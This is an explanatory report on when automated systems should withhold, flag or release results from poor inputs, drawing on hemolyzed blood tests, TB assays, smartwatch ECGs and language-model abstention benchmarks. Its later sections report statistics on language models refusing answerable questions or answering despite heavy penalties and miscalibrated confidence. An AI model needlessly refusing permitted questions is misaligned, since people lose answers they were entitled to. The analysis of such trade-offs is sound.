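|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 7% | 100% | 700 | 700 |
| Withhold on the poor scans | 45 | 5% | 90% | 550 | 750 |
| Withhold on 100 scans at random | 63 | 7% | 90% | 730 | 930 |

Gating the poor scans is the better choice only when a withheld answer costs 1. When it costs 3, the withheld answers cost 300 in total, while the 25 errors they avoid would cost 250. Chow's rule gives the same result without the totals, because a 25% chance of error is above the first limit of 10% and below the second limit of 30%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would install the gate in both cases, because it cuts the error rate from 7% to 5% in each.

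The risk-coverage curve for this model is flat at 5% up to 90% coverage, then rises to about 6% at 95% and 7% at 100%. The curve doesn't depend on how harmful it is to withhold an answer, so it can't show where to stop. To decide that, the hospital needs the error rate of the scans it would add. Moving from 90% to 100% coverage adds scans with a 25% error rate, which is worthwhile only if *W* / *E* is above 25%.

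Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of inputs withheld at each limit. Lowering the limit past 25% withholds 10% of the scans, which contribute 10% × 25% = 2.5 percentage points of error. Lowering it past 5% withholds the other 90%, which contribute 90% × 5% = 4.5 points, for a total error rate of 7%. The calculation doesn't require the right answers, provided that the error chances are accurate.

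### What a withheld answer costs

The cost of a withheld answer depends on what happens to the patient next. Suppose a repeat scan costs 0.5 in delay and trouble. If it succeeds, the model reads a good scan, and the 5% chance of error adds another 0.5. If it fails, the patient goes without an answer, at a cost of 3. With *s* as the chance of success,

*W* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *s* + 3 × (1 − *s*)

If repeat scans always work, *W* is 1, as in the favorable case above. If they work half the time, *W* is 2.25, and gating the poor scans saves only 25 points out of 700. Below a success rate of 40%, the hospital would do better to answer everything.

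Evidence from blood tests suggests that the success rate of repeat samples varies a great deal. In *The effect of hemolysis on quality control metrics for noninvasive prenatal testing*, 21 of 25 women with badly hemolyzed samples gave blood again, and none of the new samples was hemolyzed. But the second draw came eight days later on average, and few emergency patients could wait that long. In a randomized trial in an emergency department, *Effect of Early Tourniquet Release on Hemolysis in Emergency Department Phlebotomy*, 26.1% of samples in the comparison group were hemolyzed, against 17.2% when staff began to loosen the tourniquet as soon as blood entered the first tube. If second draws fail as often as first ones, about a quarter of repeats would fail with the comparison group's technique.

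A repeat sample is least likely to work when the cause of the first failure is still there. *Impact of potassium test sample rejections on routine laboratory service, South Africa* reports that a laboratory rejected 15.1% of its potassium results in 2018, and that 41.4% of those rejections were for samples that were too old. This was probably in part because some clinics were far away, and a new sample from the same clinic has to travel just as far. Lehman (2017) notes in *Hemolysis Holdup* that a clean sample may be impossible to get from a patient whose red cells are breaking inside the body.

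Some rejected samples are never replaced. Garg, Sherry and colleagues (2018), in the *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, found that staff at a British hospital sent repeats for only 69 of 144 rejected microbiology samples from intensive care. Some of the others may no longer have been needed. Follow-up was better in *Haematology specimen acceptability*, a survey of 890 Chinese laboratories by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2018). The laboratories asked for a new specimen after 83.6% of rejections and abandoned the test after 2.6%. The median delay was 43 minutes for emergency patients and 57 minutes for outpatients.

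Delay also costs money. *The Hidden Cost of Hemolyzed Blood Samples in the Emergency Department* (2021) reports that patients with hemolyzed potassium samples spend about an hour longer in the department, however urgent their condition. In a department with 100,000 visits a year, where 40% of patients have routine blood chemistry and 10% of those samples are hemolyzed, this amounts to 4,000 extra hours a year. The article estimates the cost at about $4 million, or $1,000 an hour. Estimates in its sources range from $600 to $3,000 an hour, so the total could be much lower or higher.

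The extra hour is an association, so a gate may not cause all of it. Patients whose blood is hard to draw may stay longer for other reasons. Even without a gate, a doctor who received a suspicious potassium value might have repeated the test.

Deferring to a person is a form of withholding with costs of its own. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) counts both the price of the review and the reviewer's own mistakes. If a review costs *R* and the reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, then *W* = *R* + *e* × *E*, and Chow's rule becomes

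*p* < *R* / *E* + *e*

If a review costs 0.5 and a radiologist misreads 10% of the poor scans, deferring costs 1.5 a scan, compared with 2.5 for letting the model answer. But *e* has to be the radiologist's error rate on those same poor scans. If that rate is also 25%, the hospital pays for reviews that don't reduce errors. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, makes the related point that an abstention rate alone does not show whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. According to research cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), reviewers may even do worse when they know the model abstained.

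### A gate that makes mistakes

The example so far has assumed a perfect gate. Suppose instead that the gate stops 80 of the 100 poor scans and also 180 of the 900 good ones, rates close to those of the breathing index described earlier. The model now answers 740 scans and gets 41 wrong. With *W* at 1, the total penalty is 410 points for wrong answers plus 260 for stopped scans, or 670. This gate saves less than half of the 150 points that a perfect gate would save.

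Answering from a poor scan carries an average loss of 2.5 and withholding carries a loss of 1, so each poor scan the gate stops reduces the total loss by 1.5. Each good scan it stops adds 0.5. The gate is therefore worth using as long as it stops fewer than three good scans for every poor one. If only 10 scans in 1,000 were poor, a gate with the same error rates would stop 198 good scans and 8 poor ones, and the hospital would be better off without it.

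Making a gate more cautious often doesn't make it better at distinguishing sufficient from insufficient input. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases that unfolded step by step. Models that abstained more often when the information was insufficient generally also abstained more often when it was sufficient.

### When a warning is enough

A flag leaves the decision to the reader. Suppose a reader who rejects a flagged answer is in the same position as one who never got an answer, so each rejection costs *W*. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that readers accept in spite of the warning, and *b* the share of right answers they accept. Flagging then costs less than withholding when

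*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*) < *W* / *E*

The left side is the error rate among the flagged answers that readers accept. This is Chow's rule, applied after readers have decided which ones to accept. The table shows the calculation for the 100 poor scans, with *W* at 1 and *E* at 10.

| What readers do with flagged answers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers | Cost |
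|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 25 | 75 | 25% | 250 |
| Reject 80%, right and wrong alike | 5 | 15 | 25% | 130 |
| Reject 80% of the wrong and 20% of the right | 5 | 60 | 8% | 85 |
| Receive no answers, because the gate withholds them | 0 | 0 | None | 100 |

A flag has no value if readers ignore it, and one that makes them suspicious of every answer also does worse than withholding here. Flagging is the better choice only if readers can tell which answers to doubt, which usually takes information that the system lacks. A doctor who sees a high potassium result from a hemolyzed sample can check the patient's kidney function, but a patient alone with a phone app may have nothing to check the answer against. The formula also leaves out the time readers spend reading and following up on warnings, which counts against flagging when there are many.

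Lehman discusses a case in which doctors gave too much weight to a flag. A 72-year-old man with heart failure and kidney disease came to an emergency department feeling weak. His potassium was 7.4, dangerously high, but the laboratory noted the sample was hemolyzed. The emergency doctor assumed the value was wrong and ordered a repeat test. A second doctor saw mild ECG changes consistent with high potassium but waited for the new result. It was 8.4, and the man's heart stopped almost as soon as the result arrived. He survived after emergency treatment and dialysis.

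The potassium may have risen between the two samples, or the laboratory may have been wrong about the hemolysis. Lehman thinks the second doctor should probably have started treatment before the repeat came back, because the ECG had changed and the treatment carried little risk. The flag was reasonable, but the patient had failing kidneys, so his potassium was much more likely to be truly high than that of the low-risk patients whose 66 alarms from hemolyzed samples all proved false.

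### One input, different uses

Whether the model should answer on a poor scan depends on how the answer will be used. If a hospital uses the model only to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, an error might carry a penalty of 2, since the radiologist will read every scan anyway. With *W* at 1, the limit is 50%, and the model should rank the poor scans along with the rest. If the model's answer alone decides whether a patient goes home, an error might carry a penalty of 50. The limit is then 2%, and even the good scans fail. Checking image quality can't fix that, because the model isn't accurate enough for this use.

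The limit can also depend on the answer. Suppose the hospital scores the harm of a missed bleed as 40, a false alarm as 2 and a withheld answer as 1. It should release "no bleed" only when the chance of error is below 2.5%, but it can release "bleed" when the chance of error is as high as 50%. A gate that checks the picture before the model reads it can't make this distinction. The hospital could use the quality score again after the model answers, with a stricter limit for reassuring results. The two laboratory cut-offs for hemolyzed blood depend on the size of the bias, not on how a wrong result would affect the patient.

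Patients differ in the same way. In the US study of hemolyzed potassium, Wilson and colleagues also found 35 cases in which doctors decided whether to admit or discharge a patient without repeating the test. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors were already comfortable skipping the repeat for some low-risk patients. A fixed laboratory rule could not have separated these patients from the man with failing kidneys.

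### Who should set the costs

The person who sets the limit often sees only part of the harm from withholding results. The South African laboratory priced a potassium test at about $1.90, so its 29,806 rejected requests cost it about $56,000 in a year. That figure leaves out the patient who travels to a clinic a second time and the doctor who has to treat without the result, so a laboratory that counts only its own losses will see little harm in withholding.

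Developers are also poorly placed to set the threshold. They can measure how often their model is wrong at each level of quality, but they rarely know how far patients would have to travel to another clinic. The Thai eye clinics used a threshold set by the designers, and patients had to make an extra trip as a result. It would be sensible for the developer to publish the error rates and for the hospital to decide how harmful a wrong result is relative to a repeat visit, after asking the doctors who act on the results and some of the patients who would have to come back. The hospital should record the ratio it chose so that others can challenge it when circumstances change.

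The benefit of the answer belongs in the calculation as well. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer, take away *L* points for a wrong one and take away *C* points for refusing a question it could have answered. The model should then answer when

*p* < (1 + *C*) / (1 + *L*)

With *L* at 10 and *C* at 2, the limit is 3/11, or 27%. Comparing only the two penalties gives 20%, which leads to withholding too often because it ignores the point a correct answer would earn.

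### Can anyone know the costs?

These numbers may be arbitrary, because a missed cancer and a wasted afternoon have no common unit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) acknowledges that the cost of withholding is hard to define in such cases and analyzes two alternatives that don't require it. A hospital can set a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as that allows, or set a minimum coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) prefers a coverage target because the cost of withholding is hard to define.

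But Franc and colleagues also prove that all three methods lead to the same kind of strategy, which withholds an answer when the expected loss from an error on that input exceeds a cut-off. Setting a target therefore implies a judgement about how bad a withheld answer is compared with an error, even if nobody states it. In the example, a maximum error rate of 5% and a minimum coverage of 90% both produce a gate that stops the poor scans. Anyone who chooses that gate is treating a withheld answer as less than a quarter as bad as an error. If scans can't be repeated and a withheld answer is actually 30% as bad as an error, the hospital meets its target but makes its patients worse off.

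Nguyen Hong and colleagues let administrators combine several targets when setting the threshold of their gate for medical images. Their program minimizes a weighted sum of the shortfall in accuracy, the distance from the desired rejection rate and the error in the model's probabilities. The weights express how bad each of these is relative to the others. The sum also penalizes a gate for rejecting fewer images than desired, even if it has reached the accuracy target. In their experiments the targets were 99% accuracy and 5% rejection, but on the small set of head scans the gate reached only 92.9% accuracy while rejecting 6.7% of images.

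A coverage target makes more sense when capacity is fixed. If a clinic can repeat only 50 scans a week, it should repeat the 50 most likely to mislead, so the number of available repeats sets the cutoff. Lei and colleagues use this kind of capacity limit to justify their penalty for needless refusals.

The decision also requires less precision than the objection implies. Withholding only on the poor scans is the right policy for any *W* between 0.5 and 2.5, so a committee doesn't have to agree on whether a repeat scan is a tenth or a fifth as bad as an error (*W* = 1 or 2). A wrong guess matters little if the true value is just outside that range. If a hospital assumes 1 when the truth is 3, the total harm is 750 instead of 700. A guess that is far off matters much more. If a late answer is as bad as a wrong one (*W* = 10), the same policy results in a total harm of 1,450.

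The error rates don't need to be very precise either, as long as they fall on the correct side of the limit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a limit of 20%, where it makes no difference whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%. If a hospital tested 100 poor scans and found 25 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 35%. That is precise enough if the limit is 10%, but not if it is 30%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A hospital may therefore gain more from measuring errors on poor scans than from refining its cost estimates.

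People can also compare the harm of different errors without first putting a number on each. To build a test of 15,000 questions, Lei and colleagues showed AI judges four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst consequences if a model failed, and which the mildest. A statistical model turned these choices into a severity score for each question, and human raters checked a sample. This is a practical way to rank errors, but it does not measure how bad an error is compared with a needless refusal. Lei and colleagues set the penalty for a needless refusal at 2 themselves, though they also tried other values.

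### Telling a language model the costs

A developer can put the penalties in the prompt and ask the model to apply the rule. Some language-model tests do this by stating a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns none, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points at a threshold of 90%. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that this is Chow's rule with a cost ratio of 1 − *t*, so a 90% threshold matches the 10% limit for the scans.

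Models often fail to apply a confidence threshold when deciding whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a wrong answer would carry a penalty of up to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost everything. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence in the decision changed very little.

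Wang, Zhou and their co-authors then applied the rule from outside, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But every model still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because the stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% and typically differed from its accuracy by about 50 points. An outside rule therefore needs measured error rates rather than the model's stated confidence.

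*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which leading models did refuse more as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the expected score in separate steps. The paper also cites models trained for one fixed penalty, which did better than an external confidence threshold when the penalty was high. But training builds that penalty into the model, so a hospital that weighs errors differently would need to have it retrained.

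A more capable model isn't necessarily better at making this choice. Among the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5. But it declined only 62.4% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. Switching on extended reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy from 60.5% to 73.7%, but cut its correct refusals from 82.1% to 57.6% and lowered its overall score. Half of the test's questions should be refused, a far higher share than most products would receive, so the ranking favors cautious models. Before using these scores to choose a model, a developer should recompute them with the product's own mix of questions and the harm each kind of error would cause there.

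## Reporting that there is no result

A system that withholds an answer should give the reason, because the user's next step depends on it. Trying again may well help after an invalid result (a failed test or an unusable input), but after an inconclusive one (a reading between positive and negative) the person may need a different test. If the input was out of scope, trying again won't produce a valid answer. Given only "no result", some people will repeat a test that can't work for them, and others will give up on one that would have worked the second time.

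Manufacturers don't use the terms consistently, so even a specific label can mislead. In a common blood test for tuberculosis, "indeterminate" means that a control failed. On a smartwatch, "inconclusive" often means that the heart has a rhythm the software can't classify.

### The tuberculosis blood test

A person can carry tuberculosis (TB) bacteria for years without feeling ill, so the blood test checks the immune system for a sign of infection. White blood cells that have been exposed to the bacteria release a signaling protein, interferon-gamma, when they are exposed to the bacteria's proteins again. The laboratory uses four tubes of the patient's blood. Two, TB1 and TB2, contain TB proteins. The nil tube contains nothing that should provoke a reaction, so it measures the background level of interferon-gamma. The mitogen tube contains a substance that makes almost any working white blood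 cells react, so it tests whether the patient's cells can react at all.

QIAGEN's *QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus test result interpretation*, from the test's manufacturer, gives the limits in international units per milliliter (IU/mL):

- The result is positive if nil is at most 8.0 and at least one TB tube exceeds nil by 0.35 or more, provided that this difference is also at least 25% of nil.
- It is negative if nil is at most 8.0, neither TB tube meets that condition, and mitogen exceeds nil by 0.50 or more.
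- It is indeterminate if nil is above 8.0, or if neither TB tube meets the condition and mitogen exceeds nil by less than 0.50.

Four made-up patients show how the controls work.

| Patient | Nil | TB1 | TB2 | Mitogen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | Negative |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Indeterminate, because mitogen is too low |
| C | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Positive |
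| D | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 10.0 | Indeterminate, because nil is too high |

A and B have the same readings in the TB tubes, and without the mitogen tube the test would report that both are probably not infected. But B's cells hardly react to anything, so their failure to react to TB proteins is weak evidence that B is not infected. C's mitogen reading is just as low, but the positive result stands because cells that react to TB proteins are evidently able to react. The test therefore requires more evidence for a negative result than for a positive one, much as a hospital might set a stricter limit for reporting "no bleed" than for reporting "bleed".

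An indeterminate result is invalid, not borderline, and the doctor needs to know which control failed. These limits have no borderline zone. When the controls work and the background is low, a difference of 0.34 is negative and one of 0.35 is positive.

LMHS Lab's *QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus, Blood*, an entry in a laboratory's test catalog, explains the two failures. A high nil reading can come from antibodies that interfere with the measurement, or from interferon-gamma already circulating in the blood. The catalog suggests repeating the test on a new specimen. A low mitogen reading can mean that the patient has too few lymphocytes, the white blood cells involved, or has lymphocytes that respond weakly, so a new specimen may fail in the same way. This failure is also a worrying finding about the patient, since people with weak immune systems are more likely to fall ill if they are infected.

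A laboratory error may also cause an indeterminate result. A brochure from MUHC, a hospital group in Montreal, lists incomplete washing of the test plate as one technical cause. Repeating the test once therefore seems sensible even when mitogen is low. If the second result is also indeterminate, the doctor has to rely on other evidence, such as the patient's history and a chest X-ray.

Two further problems can arise before anyone interprets the patient's readings. The first is an unsuitable sample. The Florida Department of Health tells its laboratory not to test tubes with the wrong volume of blood, tubes kept at the wrong temperature or grossly hemolyzed samples, and has a separate category for them, "unsatisfactory specimen". The second problem affects a whole batch. Innolitics' *QUANTTFERON-TB GOLD AND TB GOLD-IN-THE-TUBE*, a copy of an FDA document on an older version of the test, calls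 a run invalid if the reference samples fall outside their limits. The laboratory must then repeat the run, but the failure gives no information about any of the patients in it.

### ECGs from watches and phones

Many smartwatches can record an ECG. On an Apple Watch, the user holds a finger against the watch for 30 seconds, and the software looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. If it finds neither atrial fibrillation nor a normal rhythm, it displays one of several other labels.

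The first version of Apple's ECG app treated a noisy recording as an inconclusive result. The second made "poor recording" a separate result, according to Innolitics' *K201525 · Apple, Inc. · QDA · Oct 8, 2020 · Cardiovascular* (2020), a copy of the FDA's clearance. An archived Apple web page, *apple watch*, attributes poor recordings to movement or bad contact with the skin. It attributes inconclusive results to several possible causes, including a rhythm other than atrial fibrillation, a pacemaker, or a heart whose electrical signal is weak at the wrist. Sitting still and tightening the strap can fix a poor recording but not an unusual rhythm. Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use* makes the distinction less clear by listing noise as a possible cause of both results.

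Apple (2020) tested the second version against standard hospital ECGs recorded at the same time. Of 1,073 recordings, the app labeled 49 poor and 37 inconclusive. The hospital ECG showed another abnormal rhythm or a heart rate outside the app's range for 13 (35%) of the inconclusive recordings and nine (18%) of the poor ones. The labels therefore provide only a little information about the cause.

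The app had a separate label for out-of-scope input but often failed to recognize such input. The test included 69 recordings of other rhythms or out-of-range heart rates. The app classified 37 of them as atrial fibrillation and nine as normal, so it gave a definite answer for two-thirds of the recordings, although it was not built to classify them.

Later studies often report only one of the two rates, or combine them.

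| Study | Recordings | Poor | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, supervised test | 1,073 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Heart patients in London, sent in by choice | 1,093 | At most 5.7% | 14.7% |
| 20 heart patients over a year | 3,604 | Not reported | 5.1% |
| Home screening in the UK, thumb-held device | 1,127,264 | 3.7% | Not reported |

The London figures come from *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues, 2026). The patients had been referred for a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation and could send Apple Watch recordings to the research team. The watch left 31% of the first 1,093 recordings unclassified, including those it labeled "high heart rate". That figure overstates how often the software fails, because patients were more likely to send a recording that lacked a normal result. Other counts in the paper imply that about 13%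 of all recordings went unclassified. The figure in the third row, from *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, is also below 31%. The last row comes from a screening program described below.

An unclassified recording should not have reassured these patients. Experts who read the 342 unclassified ECGs found atrial fibrillation in 52% of them, including 68 of the 119 labeled "high heart rate". That label is particularly unfortunate because patients could mistake it for a harmless effect of climbing stairs. The percentages would be far lower in healthy people, but patients like these receive the same message.

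Patients usually tried again the same day. Ahluwalia and colleagues report that the repeat produced a classification 69% of the time, but their counts, 1,072 successes from 2,371 repeats, give 45%. Under either figure, many patients needed an option other than trying again.

An expert reader is often the better next step. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, pooled earlier studies and found that trained staff had difficulty reading only 3% of smartwatch ECGs. The software fails to give a result much more often. *Evaluation of the performance and reliability of a smartwatch capable of performing ECGs* cites a comparison of five devices in which 15% to 26% of recordings were inconclusive. Low quality explained only 13% of these, a slow heartbeat 20% and a fast one 8%. The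 researchers found no specific cause for the other 59%, so it is hard to write a helpful message about them.

Software can also fail to give a result for readable recordings from children. Apple does not intend its ECG app for anyone under 22. *Wearable and Portable Electrocardiographic Devices as Modern Cardiac Telemetry Solutions in Pediatrics*, a review covering several brands, found that about 95% to 100% of children's smartwatch traces were interpretable, yet in the studies that reported high rates of inconclusive results, the software gave that result for 23% to 38% of recordings. A parent who sees "inconclusive" may keep repeating a recording that a doctor could already read. A message such as "This app is not designed for children; show the recording to a doctor" would help prevent that.

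What happens after a non-result also depends on the instructions staff receive. *Feasibility of Mobile Single-Lead Electrocardiogram Screening for Atrial Fibrillation* (Fenske, Rossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day screening in Germany with the KardiaMobile, a small ECG device that connects to a phone. The device gave no automatic reading for 30 of 237 patients. Staff wiped the sensors, repositioned the patient's fingers and asked the patient to relax. If that didn't help quickly, they accepted the recording as inconclusive. The study plan provided a full ECG only for patients with a new atrial fibrillation alert, so in practice an inconclusive recording led to the same follow-up as a normal one. Family doctors in the Netherlands who used the same device had a better procedure. *Evaluation of the introduction of a single-lead ECG device and digital cardiologist consultation platform*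 reports that they were instructed to send any recording marked "unclassified" or "unreadable" to a panel of experts.

### What a useful message contains

A message about a non-result, or a warning attached to an answer, should cover five points:

- what was wrong with the input
- which answers this affects
- whether it is likely to make them too high or too low, or too alarming or too reassuring
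- what to do next
- whether trying again is likely to help

The standard comments for hemolyzed blood cover several of these in a sentence or two, but many other comments do not. Vanker and Faull (2017), in *Laboratory test result interpretation for primary care doctors in South Africa*, surveyed 552 doctors, of whom 78% rated interpretive comments on laboratory results as very useful. But some complained that the comments they received were general, ignored the patient's age and earlier results, and recommended no further tests or treatment. Only 7% of the doctors invited responded, so the 78% may not be typical, but the complaints are specific enough to be worth acting on.

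The last point on the list is the one most often missing, and it needs evidence. *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation* (Prathivadi Bhayankaram, Mant and colleagues, 2024) studied people in the UK aged 70 and over who recorded their own ECGs at home four times a day for three weeks. Most never made a poor recording. Of the 1,088 who made many, 165 got a coaching call from staff. In that group, the typical share of poor recordings fell from 42% in the first three days to 18% in the last eleven. Among those who got no call, it fell from 33% to 14%. The researchers did not assign the calls at random, so the comparison is imperfect, but practice alone seems to have helped most people. A message on this device could honestly encourage a beginner to try again. It should change after a week or two, because roughly 30% or more of the recordings from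 a quarter of these people were still poor at the end.

The same points apply to an AI assistant. Suppose a tenant uploads a 12-page lease and asks when it ends and whether there is a fee for leaving early. Three pages come through blank. A typical vague reply would be:

> Sorry, I wasn't able to fully process your document. Please try again.

The tenant can't tell from this whether the file was too large, the question was unclear or the assistant doesn't handle leases. A better version would be:

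> I can't tell whether you'd pay a fee for leaving early, because pages 7 to 9 of your lease came through blank. The other pages don't mention a fee, but the missing ones could, so leaving may not be free. The blank pages don't affect the end date, which page 2 gives as June 30. Could you check whether pages 7 to 9 are readable in your own copy? If they are, uploading them again will probably work. If they're blank there too, you could ask your landlord for a complete copy.

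This withholds one answer and releases the other, like a laboratory that reports only the unaffected tests from a hemolyzed sample. If the assistant is to flag the answer about the fee instead, the message might be:

> Pages 7 to 9 of your lease came through blank. I found no fee for leaving early on the other nine pages, but there could be one on the missing pages. It's worth checking them before you give notice, either by uploading them again or by reading them yourself. If they're blank in your copy too, you could ask your landlord for a complete one.

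The flagged version suits a tenant who is idly comparing apartments, but withholding the finding is safer if the tenant is about to give notice, because they are likely to remember "I found no fee" and forget the flag.

Both messages require the software that found the blank pages to report which ones were blank. If it reports only "document failed", the model may make up a reason. When pages are missing, the direction of the error follows from the question, but for a blurred photo, a developer would have to measure it on deliberately blurred pictures. If nobody has done so, the message should state that the error could go either way.

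### Where the warning goes

Lippi and colleagues accept a comment on a hemolyzed sample either directly below the number or in a note at the end of the report. The choice may not matter much on a printed page that a doctor reads in full. It matters more in an AI answer, because people copy the sentence they need into an email or a patient's record and leave out the rest. The warning is therefore safest at the start of that sentence. Someone who copies "On the nine readable pages, there is no fee" also copies most of the warning, but would probably miss a disclaimer three paragraphs later.

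Where readers tend to overlook comments, the European recommendation suggests printing "see comment" in place of the number. This also stops other software from using the number without the comment. A hospital program that plots potassium over time or triggers an alert above 5.5 will treat a flagged 5.8 as reliable unless its designers programmed it to read the flag.

But "see comment" adds a step for a doctor in a hurry, and it can leave a gap in the graph that another reader takes to mean nobody ordered the test. Some screens show the comment only after a click, so the doctor may not find the value at all. Lippi and colleagues leave the decision to each institution, based on an analysis of the risks to its patients. A reasonable rule would be to replace the value wherever it can appear without its comment, and to leave it in place where the two always appear together.

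A system with no result should report that in a separate status field rather than put another number in the value's place. Such a number could distort an average, as the brain monitor's code for a missing reading can. Distinct status codes for invalid, inconclusive and out-of-scope results let software route each one differently.

Some non-results are too urgent for a written comment. In Vanker and Faull's survey, 82% of doctors found it very useful for the laboratory to contact them about critically abnormal results. The laboratory should arguably also phone when it withholds a potassium result for a patient with failing kidneys. Asking the doctor to call the laboratory is less reliable, since 36% said that difficulty reaching the right person was an important reason they didn't call more often.

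### What the rules require

The US federal rules on rejected specimens let each laboratory choose its own criteria and wording, which helps explain why laboratories use so many different terms for degrees of hemolysis. A laboratory can comply by reporting "specimen hemolyzed, test canceled", which covers little more than the first point on the list above.

The 2022 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires a process that considers the patient's best interests when a sample is compromised. If the laboratory accepts such a sample because it is critical or irreplaceable, the report must identify the problem and, where relevant, advise caution in interpreting the results. The report does not have to state the direction of the error. The standard binds only laboratories that seek accreditation or whose national rules require it.

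US rules for medical devices concentrate on getting a good input. When the FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, it created a category for software that screens eye photos for disease. Manufacturers in this category must specify the minimum camera hardware, provide training in taking good pictures, and warn in the labeling about factors that spoil them. The rule for over-the-counter ECG software, which Innolitics reproduces, requires tests showing that the device can obtain an ECG good enough to analyze, and that users can interpret the output correctly and know when to seek medical care. A manufacturer could hardly show that users interpret the output correctly without testing how they understand "inconclusive", but neither rule prescribes how to word a non-result.

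The EU AI Act divides responsibility for the input between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to include specifications for the input data where appropriate. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and, to the extent that they control the input data, ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

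A clinic that photographs its own patients controls its input and would have this duty. A company whose customers upload photos from home controls much less, though it can still check the quality of what arrives. A person who uses an app privately is not a deployer under the Act. The wording concerns whether the data suit the purpose, so it does not directly require a clinic to withhold an answer when a single photo is blurred. A precise input specification in the provider's instructions would bind the clinic more directly, because deployers must follow those instructions.

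As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force moved the main start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The 2027 date applies to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, so it would cover software like that in the dispatch case. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

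Even then, the requirements will not fully apply to every system. According to Orrick, a listed system already on the market before the 2027 date will have to meet them only if its provider substantially modifies it afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The European Commission can also limit the Act's duties where the law for a particular kind of product already contains equivalent ones. In the meantime, a hospital that buys a system can ask for the same information by contract: what input the system needs, what it displays when the input falls short, and what each message means.

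## Validating a system that sometimes gives no result

A hospital considering buying a system with a gate will want to know how accurate the system is. The published accuracy figure depends heavily on how the evaluators handled people who got no result. If they left those people out, the system will probably look better than it performs in use.

### Three accuracies from one set of data

Suppose evaluators try a screening test on 200 sick and 800 healthy people. The test gives no result for 40 of the sick and 80 of the healthy. Of the other 160 sick people, 144 test positive, and of the other 720 healthy people, 684 test negative.

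Evaluators usually report sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Both figures depend on how the evaluators count the 120 non-results.

| What happens to the 120 non-results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators drop them | 144/160 = 90% | 684/720 = 95% |
| The clinic sends these people home, as if they had tested negative | 144/200 = 72% | 764/800 = 95.5% |
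| The clinic refers them, as if they had tested positive | 184/200 = 92% | 684/800 = 85.5% |

The first row covers only people who got a result from the test, and a clinic can't identify them in advance. The other two rows describe policies that clinics follow. In the German heart screening, an inconclusive recording led to the same follow-up as a normal one, as in the second row. The Dutch family doctors sent inconclusive recordings to experts, which is closer to the third.

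Referral finds more of the sick, but the number of people referred rises from 180 to 300, and the share of them who are sick falls from 80% to 61%. The 92% sensitivity also assumes that everyone referred attends. If only half of the 40 sick people without a result attended, sensitivity would be 82%.

A non-result can itself be evidence of disease. Its likelihood ratio is the share of sick people who get it divided by the share of healthy people who get it:

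LR = (40/200) / (80/800) = 0.20 / 0.10 = 2

A ratio of 1 would mean that the non-result carries no information about the disease. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of being sick, from 1:4 before the test to 1:2 after it. A person with no result therefore has about a 33% chance of being sick, compared with about 2% for a person who tests negative.

### The six-cell table

The usual table of test results has four cells, for sick and healthy people who test positive or negative. Simel, Feussner and colleagues objected in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987) that this format leads researchers to leave out patients with any other result, or to put them in a cell where they don't belong. They proposed adding a row for these other results.

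| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 144 | 36 |
| No result | 40 | 80 |
| Negative | 16 | 684 |

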